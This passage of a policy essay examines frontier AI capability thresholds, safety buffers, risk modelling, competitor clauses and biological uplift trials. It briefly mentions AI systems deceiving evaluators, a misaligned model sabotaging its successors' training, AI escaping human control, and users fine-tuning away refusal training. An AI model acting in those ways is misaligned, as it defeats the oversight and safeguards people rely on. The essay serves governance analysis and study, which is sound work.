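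Companies have kept changing their wording since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now lists capability thresholds in a table of industry-wide recommendations, beside the safeguards recommended for each. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research. The table below paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, and gives dates for Anthropic's entries.

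| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | Significant help to people with a basic technical background (December 2025) | High: meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: help for an expert in creating a highly dangerous new threat | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| **Cyberattacks** | No formal threshold, only a commitment to investigate (May 2025) | High: automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: the same kind of work against many hardened critical systems, without human help | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
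| **AI research** | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve (November 2026) | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

The biological thresholds depend most on judgement. In the worked example, a model that raises an attacker's chances by 60 percent and one that quadruples them could both count as giving "significant" help. Two companies with the same wording could therefore stop at different levels of capability. Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but someone still has to decide what counts as severe.

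For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes a task and a type of target, which testers can turn into an experiment more easily than they can an amount of harm. Meta's framework is even more specific. One outcome Meta aims to prevent is the automated end-to-end compromise of a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is twice the old pace, at which a year's progress takes six months. OpenAI's Critical level is five times the old pace, at which a year's progress takes about ten weeks. A company whose research had tripled in speed would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but be well short of OpenAI's Critical level, although it might have reached OpenAI's lower level for AI research long before.

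Anthropic's research threshold concerns the company's rate of progress as well as what a single model can do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

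A model can also cross a threshold while the risk remains small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning should come before the risk is large, so nobody can tell from a crossed threshold how large the danger is unless the developer has also published the risk model that connects the two.

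### How much of the derivation do companies publish?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed grading of the frameworks so far. It assesses twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard.

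Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so closing much of the gap does not depend on new science.

Risk analysis, which includes the derivation of thresholds, had a median of 17 percent and a top score of 28, for OpenAI. The grades follow the derivation quite closely:

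| Part of the derivation | What the graders found |
|---|---|
| A tolerable risk, with both probability and severity | No company states one |
| A capability threshold in numbers | Eight of the twelve companies score 10 percent or less |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | No company scores above 10 percent |
| Reasons to think that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable | No company scores above 50 percent, and six score 10 or less |

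Some companies put numbers on the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither states how probable such an event may become before the company must act, a figure that the first step of the worked example requires.

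For safeguards, Stelling and colleagues suggest a target such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Outsiders could use such a target to check whether a developer had met its own condition for releasing a model. Numerical targets would also be easier to break, which may be why companies avoid them. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

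The grades give a company credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high, and they cover only what the frameworks commit to, so a company with careful private analysis could score badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and graders disagree. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the scores do not cover the rewrite of February 2026. These problems make the exact ranking doubtful, but they do not affect the finding that no company states a tolerable probability of harm, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

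*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that a developer relying on capability thresholds struggles to justify its safeguards, because it has not connected them to any particular accident or attack. The paper adds that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that capability tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies' threshold definitions are largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. It cites "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons as a phrase that identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. The three studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of all of them.

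### Could better risk models supply the numbers?

Jackson and colleagues compare two methods for producing the missing estimates, each developed partly by members of their team. They held a workshop with 22 experts on the remaining obstacles.

One method begins with scenarios. Analysts choose a type of attacker, target and attack, then use historical data to estimate how often attackers without AI try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage they cause. Experts then look at a model's benchmark results and judge how far the model would raise each number. Because the experts are unsure, the analysts turn their answers into ranges and draw random values from those ranges many times to get a spread of possible outcomes. A companion study applied this method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack studied, in some cases by bringing in less skilled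 attackers and in others by letting attackers work faster.

A range of outcomes reflects uncertainty better than a single figure, but it requires the government to decide how large a chance of exceeding its ceiling it could accept. Suppose that in the worked example, experts could say only that a Level B model multiplies an attacker's chances by between 1.2 and 4. The yearly probability would then lie between 0.11 and 0.25 percent, a range that includes the ceiling. A safety buffer is one way to allow for this uncertainty, but it also stops some harmless models.

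The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. It can include defences as well as attacks, and it can estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a stated limit, which is the form of answer a regulator would want. However, it needs a lot of information. A factor with three yes-or-no influences requires eight probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving after each wave of attacks.

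Both methods need data that hardly exists. Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, not how often people will use it to cause harm. Records of past incidents rarely include AI's role. Experts can fill some gaps, but their estimates are poor when they have no evidence to calibrate against.

Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent. The worked example likewise treated the share of attackers who get help and the value of that help as unrelated. If the attackers most determined to get round an AI model's refusals are also the ones who can best use its advice, the example understates the risk. Checking for such links is laborious, because even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

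Even an unfinished risk model is still useful because it shows which step of an attack is hardest for an amateur, and a capability threshold should be tied to the difficulty of that step. But such a model is a poor basis for writing a precise numerical threshold into a statute. This supports Koessler and colleagues' preference for using risk estimates as one input among several.

### Marginal risk, and the choice of a baseline

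Many developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. This makes sense for dangers that exist without AI, such as attacks on computer networks, because a developer should not have to answer for every attack. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for such cases, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, the baseline is close to zero, so the marginal risk almost equals the total risk.

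The difficulty is choosing a baseline, because different baselines can lead to different thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models, or competitors' models.

In the worked example, the limit on added risk is 0.05 percentage points. Compared with a world without AI, a Level C model adds 0.15 points, three times the limit. If a competitor already sells a Level C model to the same attackers, a second model with exactly the same capabilities adds almost no risk, and the developer may release it without safeguards.

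A baseline that moves with each release also allows small increases in risk to add up. Suppose a company compares each new model with its last one, and each adds 0.04 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack. Every release passes, but after ten of them the probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, more than three times the original ceiling. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog that does not notice the water heating up.

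Several frameworks include a comparison with competitors. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a model with a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta puts the comparison in the threshold itself, which a model meets only if it would "uniquely enable" the harm.

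These clauses can be reasonable when the same advice is freely available elsewhere, because a company that withholds its model then gives up the benefits and protects hardly anyone. But this depends on the competitor's model staying as available as it is now. The competitor might add safeguards next month, or its model might refuse requests that the new one answers. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting models that competitors are only expected to release, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

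A government, unlike a single company, can require safeguards from every developer under its jurisdiction. The argument that a competitor's model gives the same help is much weaker when the competitor faces the same rule, though it still applies to models from abroad and to weights that anyone can already download. The state laws take this approach when they bar developers from citing other foundation models as a public source of the same information.

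OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids the drift, but that baseline is becoming harder to measure. As attackers begin to use AI without leaving a trace, researchers will be able to confirm fewer recorded attacks as carried out without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then be able to measure what AI adds only by recruiting people and comparing their work with and without a model.

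## Where must the bar sit so that a stopped lab poses little danger?

The claim that a stopped lab can be almost harmless comes from an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023. *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023) had called for a global stop to frontier AI development. In the comments, Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, put the probability of doom at around 80 percent. But he considered a global stop unworkable and preferred government-enforced scaling policies.

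A commenter named Akash asked whether a government should pause scaling across the whole country when one company's model fails a test. Hubinger thought only that company should stop. Akash accepted this for an ability such as hacking, but not for abilities that could let AI systems seize control or build better AI, when three to ten other companies might be only a few months behind.

Hubinger replied that the leading lab must stop and try to show, for example, that it understands its model well enough to keep scaling. If it cannot, its rivals catch up and have to stop at the same point, which he wrote "shouldn't be dangerous" if the thresholds are in the right places. If the leader succeeds, it stays ahead until the next threshold, where it needs stronger evidence.

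This plan doesn't require a government to halt an entire industry on one day, and it rewards the lab that makes its model safe first. But if no lab manages to do that, several will hold models at the threshold, perhaps for years. Suppose each lab has a 1 percent chance per year of having its model's weights stolen, and the thefts are independent. With ten labs, the chance of at least one theft is almost 10 percent a year. The threshold may therefore need to be lower if ten labs will be stopped there than if only one will.

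Hubinger's argument needs four conditions:

- The test triggers before the model is dangerous.
- The same threshold binds every lab.
- A model that was safe when its developer stopped does not become dangerous later.
- No dangerous ability escapes the tests.

A reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out a related assumption, that models will trigger the tests a substantial period before they threaten human survival. Hubinger had only a rough idea of how far away that danger was. He told Colbourn he was "quite confident" that at least a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling remained "before the world ends", and his worry started with the generation after next.

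Colbourn thought such a margin was a reason to stop immediately. His essay put growth in effective compute at 10.5x a year, a figure reached by multiplying 4.2x from more training compute by 2.5x from better algorithms. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under two years. Hubinger also wanted binding law within a few years, so both thought time was short, but they disagreed about whether anyone could let scaling continue and still stop it in time.

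### Anthropic's safety buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute between the capability level its tests were meant to detect and the dangerous level. The company worried about overshooting a threshold by accident, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time.

Anthropic committed to test its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The buffer was larger than the 4x interval so that training could continue during the tests.

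If a test triggered and the stronger security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would activate it and go on training. Otherwise it would pause and study the model. What happened next depended on the finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to dangerous | Write new tests and update the policy before training resumes |
| The model is close to dangerous | Keep training paused until the company has defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place |
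| The model is already past the danger level | Lock down the weights at once and decide whether to delete them |

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep access to existing models.

The policy let the company end its own pause by concluding that the test had been too cautious. That conclusion may often be right, since a test with a large buffer is meant to trigger early. But a law that copied this procedure would need somebody other than the stopped lab to decide whether to replace the test.

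### How long would the margin last?

Suppose a model triggers the test at some level of effective compute and becomes dangerous at six times that level. A model just under the trigger at one test can have almost four times as much effective compute by the next test. The remaining margin is then about 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5x. A model that reached the trigger exactly when the developer tested it would have the full 6x.

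The lab now stops training, but people keep finding ways to get more out of finished models. If these improvements are worth a fixed multiple of effective compute each year, the margin lasts for:

months until danger = 12 × ln(margin) ÷ ln(yearly multiple)

With a margin of 1.5x and improvements worth 3x a year, the model becomes dangerous after about 4.4 months. At 6x a year, it takes about 2.7 months. The 3x and 6x rates are illustrative rather than measured. Colbourn's figure of 2.5x a year for algorithms would give about 5.3 months.

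If the model improves 3x a year, testing every three months would catch the problem, because the model would have improved by only about 1.3x at the first retest. At 6x a year, it would already be past the danger level by then. A retest can only give a warning, and since the lab has already stopped training, its remaining options are to restrict the model further, protect it better or delete it.

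The same assumptions show how large a buffer must be for a stop of a given length:

buffer needed = test interval × (yearly multiple)^(years stopped)

| Length of the stop | Buffer needed at 3x a year | Buffer needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.3x | 6.3x |
| 6 months | 6.9x | 9.8x |
| 1 year | 12x | 24x |
| 2 years | 36x | 144x |

A 6x buffer would therefore suit a company that needed a few months to finish its security work. It is much too small for Hubinger's scenario, in which every lab may wait until researchers learn how to show that a powerful model is safe. Testing at every doubling would halve all the figures in the table. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need either tests that frequent or a larger buffer.

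Training efficiency is only a rough proxy for improvements to a finished model. It measures how much less compute a developer needs to train a new model to a given level. Some advances, such as a better network design, help only new models, while others, such as better tools or more computing time for each answer, help a finished model without changing the compute needed for training. The margin could therefore last longer or run out sooner than an estimate based on training efficiency, and one new technique could use up most of it at once.

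Anthropic defined scaling to include raising a model's capabilities through better algorithms, so a pause in scaling would have limited its own improvements to a model, but not those made by a thief or by customers building tools around a model already on sale. The policy partly allowed for this by counting a model as over the threshold if additional techniques costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost could give it the dangerous ability. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that limit is $1 million.

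But this allowance covered only the best techniques known at the time, and as Krueger pointed out, new ones appear often. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* described an ideal pause that would halt hardware progress first, then algorithmic progress, and then scaling. That order would protect a stopped model's margin much better than halting scaling alone, but it would require far more international coordination than Hubinger's plan.

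### What became of the buffer?

Anthropic's new version of the policy took effect on 15 October 2024. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the new version, the policy now requires a comprehensive assessment after six months or a more than 4x increase in effective compute. At the illustrative rate of 3x a year, six months of improvements amount to 1.7x, more than the smallest margin under the original scheme.

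The critique also accused the company of describing an old threshold as merely a "yellow line", or early warning, after the policy had presented it as the threshold itself. A reply called this a difference in terminology, but it affects any estimate of the safety buffer, because there is room between the published threshold and the danger level only if the threshold is an early warning.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in May 2025, Anthropic checked whether a model was "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. It would fully assess a model if the model showed a 4x gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, and without one, nobody can say with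 much confidence how many months a model's margin below the thresholds will last.

The full assessment asked whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of enhancing it. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, because an unclear result leads to more safeguards. But "sufficiently far" is a less precise standard than 6x, which an auditor could at least try to check.

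For AI research, version 2.2 also used an easier checkpoint, the ability to perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic would treat a model that had not reached this checkpoint as below both of its thresholds for automated research. The gap between the checkpoint and the thresholds is a buffer measured in task difficulty. This buffer is probably easier to defend than one set as a multiple of compute, because it concerns what the model can do. It still works only if no model could automate research while failing at routine engineering.

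### Does a buffer only move the moment of transition?

Early critics of the safety buffer argued that it only changes the timing of the problem. However early the test triggers, some training run will produce the first model that needs stronger protection, and a lab with weaker protection will be running it. Upgrading the lab before that run would be safer. Suppose researchers see a 10 percent chance that the next 4x increase in compute will trigger the test. The policy did not specify whether that was low enough to proceed, or what it would cost to upgrade too early.

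Defenders replied that the buffer exists for this situation. When the test triggers, the model is still below the danger level, and the lab adds the stronger protection before going further. The lab could raise the chance of noticing in time about as high as it liked by making the tests more sensitive. They considered this an engineering problem, not a flaw in the idea.

The reply is convincing as long as the buffer is as large as the lab believes. A lab that overestimates the buffer may discover the mistake only after training a dangerous model that it cannot protect. More sensitive tests also cause more false alarms, which give a lab reasons to replace the tests.

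A regulator could reduce the problem by acting on forecasts. Anthropic's first policy required the company to make an internal forecast before each training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level, though it did not have to act on the forecast. A law could require companies to have the next level's security in place before any run with a forecast likelihood above, say, 10 percent. Companies would then have a reason to make low forecasts, so someone would have to compare the forecasts with the results.

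### AI that speeds up AI research

Any safety margin lasts less time if AI systems speed up AI research. Davidson (2025) proposes a threshold for this ability in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he calls a rough research note. He sets the danger level at AI that makes a lab's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress includes better training algorithms, prompts, tools and fine-tuning, but not additional chips.

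Suppose a lab used to halve the compute needed for a given ability every 12 months. At Davidson's danger level, it would halve it every four months, so after a year the ability would need only one-eighth of the compute. He compares this with going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without any more training compute, but from a much more capable starting point. He thinks this pace would probably require AI that can automate more than 75 percent of research and development tasks.

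The same speed-up would make a safety margin run out sooner. If improvements to training carried over to the finished model, a margin of 1.5x would last about seven months at the old pace, but little more than two months at three times that pace. A stopped lab that keeps using its best model for research could therefore use up its own margin, and its discoveries could also help other labs if they leaked.

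Davidson would have labs without strong protective measures pause at an earlier warning sign, when the pace of software progress doubles. He defines this as three years' worth of progress in 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. He chose a long period so that a short run of luck would be less likely to meet the threshold. If AI is very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

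The long period can delay the warning. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1x to 3x over 18 months. The average is 2x, so the lab completes three years of progress and receives its warning just as it reaches the danger level. The six-month version would trigger after 12 months, when the pace was about 2.3x. A regulator using Davidson's idea should probably rely on the shorter period and tolerate some false alarms.

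Davidson's second warning sign is meant for sudden acceleration. A lab might give its model ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them without help will not speed up progress much. It must be very implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of progress, but the test doesn't need to measure the speed-up accurately. If a model passes, the lab pauses. It may then let a few employees use the model in a randomised trial to find out how much it helps them.

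Davidson wants demanding protections in place before development continues. Security must withstand both a well-resourced state and the lab's own AI systems. Controls on those systems must prevent a misaligned model from sabotaging the training of its successors. A responsible outside body must approve the most important decisions, including any decision to increase capabilities rapidly. A model at 3x would be much less dangerous if its lab already had these protections. A lab without them would have to stop at 2x, the level of Anthropic's latest research threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold of 5x is well above Davidson's danger level.

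### Do dangerous abilities rise together?

If dangerous abilities rise together, as Hubinger expected, a few tests could cover many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of.

But even perfectly correlated abilities can become dangerous at different times. Suppose, with invented figures, that help with cyberattacks becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ operations of effective compute and advice on biological weapons at 4 × 10²⁶. A regulator that tests only the biological ability, with a 6x buffer, would set the trigger at about 6.7 × 10²⁵. A model just below the trigger could reach four times as much compute, about 2.7 × 10²⁶, before the next test. It would still be below the danger level for biological weapons but at 2.7 times the level for cyberattacks.

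A single test is enough only if it measures the ability that becomes dangerous first, or if the buffer also covers the gap between that ability and the one tested. Someone has to study both abilities to find that gap, so a single test would save much less effort than Hubinger hoped. The order in which abilities become dangerous might also change, for example if a developer trained a model on a large collection of biological data.

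This problem gets worse if labs suppress whatever the tests measure, as the earlier objection predicted. The commenter who raised that objection added that even a lab trying to suppress dangerous abilities in general would probably check its methods mostly on the tested ones. Anthropic's first policy offered a partial defence by applying the threshold to a model at any stage of training, including before the developer had taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Testing at that stage shows an ability that later training would hide, but it cannot help if the developer has removed only the tested subject from the training data.

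Research ability is a better candidate for a general alarm. Painter (2025) explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that once AI systems can automate AI research, a developer can hardly make confident claims about what else they will be unable to do. Painter is policy director at METR, which advises companies on their frameworks. His argument does not depend on abilities being correlated in today's models, because a system that can improve itself may acquire the missing ones. Biological tests would still be needed, since a model could help with a weapon long before it could automate research.

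Some readers of *RSPs are pauses done right* wanted a limit that did not depend on choosing the right tests. One proposed adding compute thresholds to guard against models that deceive their evaluators. Another argued that a sufficiently capable model could kill everyone before the evaluators had written their report, so governments should restrict training runs. Tests during training reduce that danger if they trigger early enough. A cap on compute would stop some harmless models, but it would also limit abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

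### Can one threshold bind every lab?

In Hubinger's scenario, the rivals stop where the leader stopped. The current state laws cannot produce this result, because they let each large developer choose its own thresholds. If the leader stopped when its research reached twice its old pace, and a rival had promised to stop only at five times its old pace, the rival would overtake the leader and enter the range the leader considered too dangerous.

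Voluntary policies also weaken when a competitor ignores them. Anthropic's first policy said that risks from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose the same risks. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Later versions replaced this with the broader clause on lowering safeguards when a competitor crosses a threshold.

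*Responsible scaling policy v3*, by the person who led the 2026 rewrite, says the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This is fair, but the emergency described in 2023 was much narrower than the later exception.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the rewrite went further, turning some of the company's former unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone. It still commits to some measures regardless of what its competitors do, including at least its existing level of protection for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. This approach is easier to defend as a view of what the industry needs than as a substitute for a common rule, because no company will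 stop if each waits for the others.

Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a competitor had crossed one. The original proposal for scaling policies had an escape clause for developers who believed that the risk was already intolerably high and that stopping would make it worse. They could continue, but were supposed to notify the authorities and call for government intervention. Painter wanted companies to be much clearer about what they would have to do in that case.

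He also saw some reason for hope. If several companies publish the limits they wish everyone had to obey, and admit that they are crossing them only because of each other, a government can see what rule would solve the problem. That is a good argument for publishing thresholds, but publishing them helps only if the government acts before the labs have gone too far past them. A national law would also not cover foreign labs. Colbourn wanted a global stop for this reason, with large clusters of AI chips under international controls like those on enriched uranium. A threshold shared across countries would need much of the same monitoring.

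### Why open weights need a lower threshold

A developer can restrict access to a closed model if a later test shows that it has become dangerous, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The buffer for an open model must therefore cover all the improvements outsiders will make while the model remains useful to attackers. At the illustrative rate of 3x a year, that would be 27x over three years, compared with about 1.3x for a closed model that its developer retests every three months. Improvements to an ageing model probably slow down, so 27x may be too high, but an open model clearly needs a larger buffer.

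Open release also makes safeguards much weaker. In its first policy, Anthropic wrote that users could almost certainly remove refusal training by fine-tuning the model for less than 1 percent of its training cost. The policy required experts to attack a model in every form the company would make available, and warned that a model at the next safety level might be unable to pass if the company released the weights. With good safeguards, a developer may still be able to offer a closed model safely above a capability threshold, but it may be unable to release an open model above the same threshold at all.

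Stolen weights are as exposed as published ones, so the right threshold for a stopped lab depends on its security. A lab that could not keep out an ordinary criminal group should stop at about the level where publishing the weights would become unsafe. A lab that could keep out a state might safely hold a more capable model, although its staff could still misuse the model, and the model could do harm during testing.

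If one of the stopped labs in Hubinger's argument published its weights, anyone could start improving a model at the threshold, and the other labs' care would make little difference. A law based on his argument would have to prohibit publishing weights starting at a lower level than the one at which closed labs stop scaling.

The limit for open weights could rise as society's defences improve. Anthropic's first policy allowed a model to move down a safety level if defences against biological or cyber risks advanced, or if the dangerous information became more widely available. A critic accepted the first reason but worried that the second would give companies an incentive to let such information spread. A regulator could adopt only the first, which might let developers publish a model that can find serious software flaws once the owners of the affected systems had fixed those flaws.

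## Can tests show that a model has reached the bar?

A safety buffer works only if a test triggers in time, and no test directly measures whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers can't run the decisive experiment with a real pathogen, so they have to choose a substitute and decide beforehand which result will count.

### From a threshold to a test

The cheapest substitute for testing a dangerous task directly is a proxy task, which requires some of the same knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent. But a model that can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to help a beginner complete it.

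In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge how dangerous its answers are. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said that one gave him parts of an attack plan he had not thought to ask about (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming cannot settle that dispute because it does not test whether a reader could use the answers to cause harm.

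In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without a model and compare how many succeed. This test comes closest to measuring what the threshold describes, but it takes months.

Any test method needs a decision rule that connects its result to an action. Until recently, companies could use a simple rule, treating the risk as low if a model did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the main uplift trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) that benchmarks can therefore no longer clearly show that a model is below the bar. They also do not clearly show that a model has reached it.

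### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours each weekday on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes.

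Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6 percent, this interval corresponds to a true rate with AI of about 1.6 to 17 percent, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

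The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 percent. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

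The researchers learned more from tracking smaller steps. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome they had registered in advance.

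A factor of 1.42 could greatly raise an amateur's chance of building a bioweapon if it applied to every step. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with some steps leaves an amateur's overall odds extremely low, because seven steps that each have a 50 percent chance of success give less than a 1 percent chance of completing all seven. That holds if AI helps with only one or two steps, but raising the chance at every step by a factor of 1.42, to 71 percent, would raise the overall chance from 0.8 to about 9 percent. The trial gave no sign of such compounding, since the same statistical model put the effect on the three core tasks together at 1.32. But the trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or deploying a weapon.

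### Why did AI help so little?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and cannot easily write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this. If this explanation is correct, better models may not change the result much until they can teach by demonstration.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, gives a different explanation. The researchers checked participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. The first step, choosing the right fragments, can be done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used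 the wrong ones. Only 29 people used fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

So the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). The higher figure may be an overestimate, because the people who spotted the right fragments were perhaps more able than the rest. Still, some of the failure came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A null result from 2025 is therefore poor evidence about a model released a year later.

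The UK's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. The institute also said that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a workable protocol comes before carrying one out, so the two studies need not conflict. A threshold worded as "significant help" does not specify which of these stages it covers.

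### Above the bar, or not shown to be below it?

Suppose a law sets the threshold where AI doubles an amateur's chance of success, and the only evidence is the trial's main result. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 contains 2. A regulator cannot show that the models have reached the threshold, and the developer cannot show that they have not. Whether safeguards apply then depends on who has to prove what:

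| Decision rule | When the evidence is unclear | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards apply once somebody shows that the model is above the threshold | The developer releases the model without them | The public |
| Safeguards apply unless somebody rules out that the model is above the threshold | The developer must add them | The developer and its customers |

The choice of rule also affects whether developers want better tests. Under the first rule, a developer has little reason to pay for a larger trial, since the result could only add to its burdens. Under the second, a good trial may free the developer from safeguards its model does not need.

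Anthropic's requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold is an example of the second rule. It applied when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic activated the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) without establishing that the model needed them. In a notice reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the company explained that it could not clearly rule out the risk, though it had done so for every earlier model. It did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

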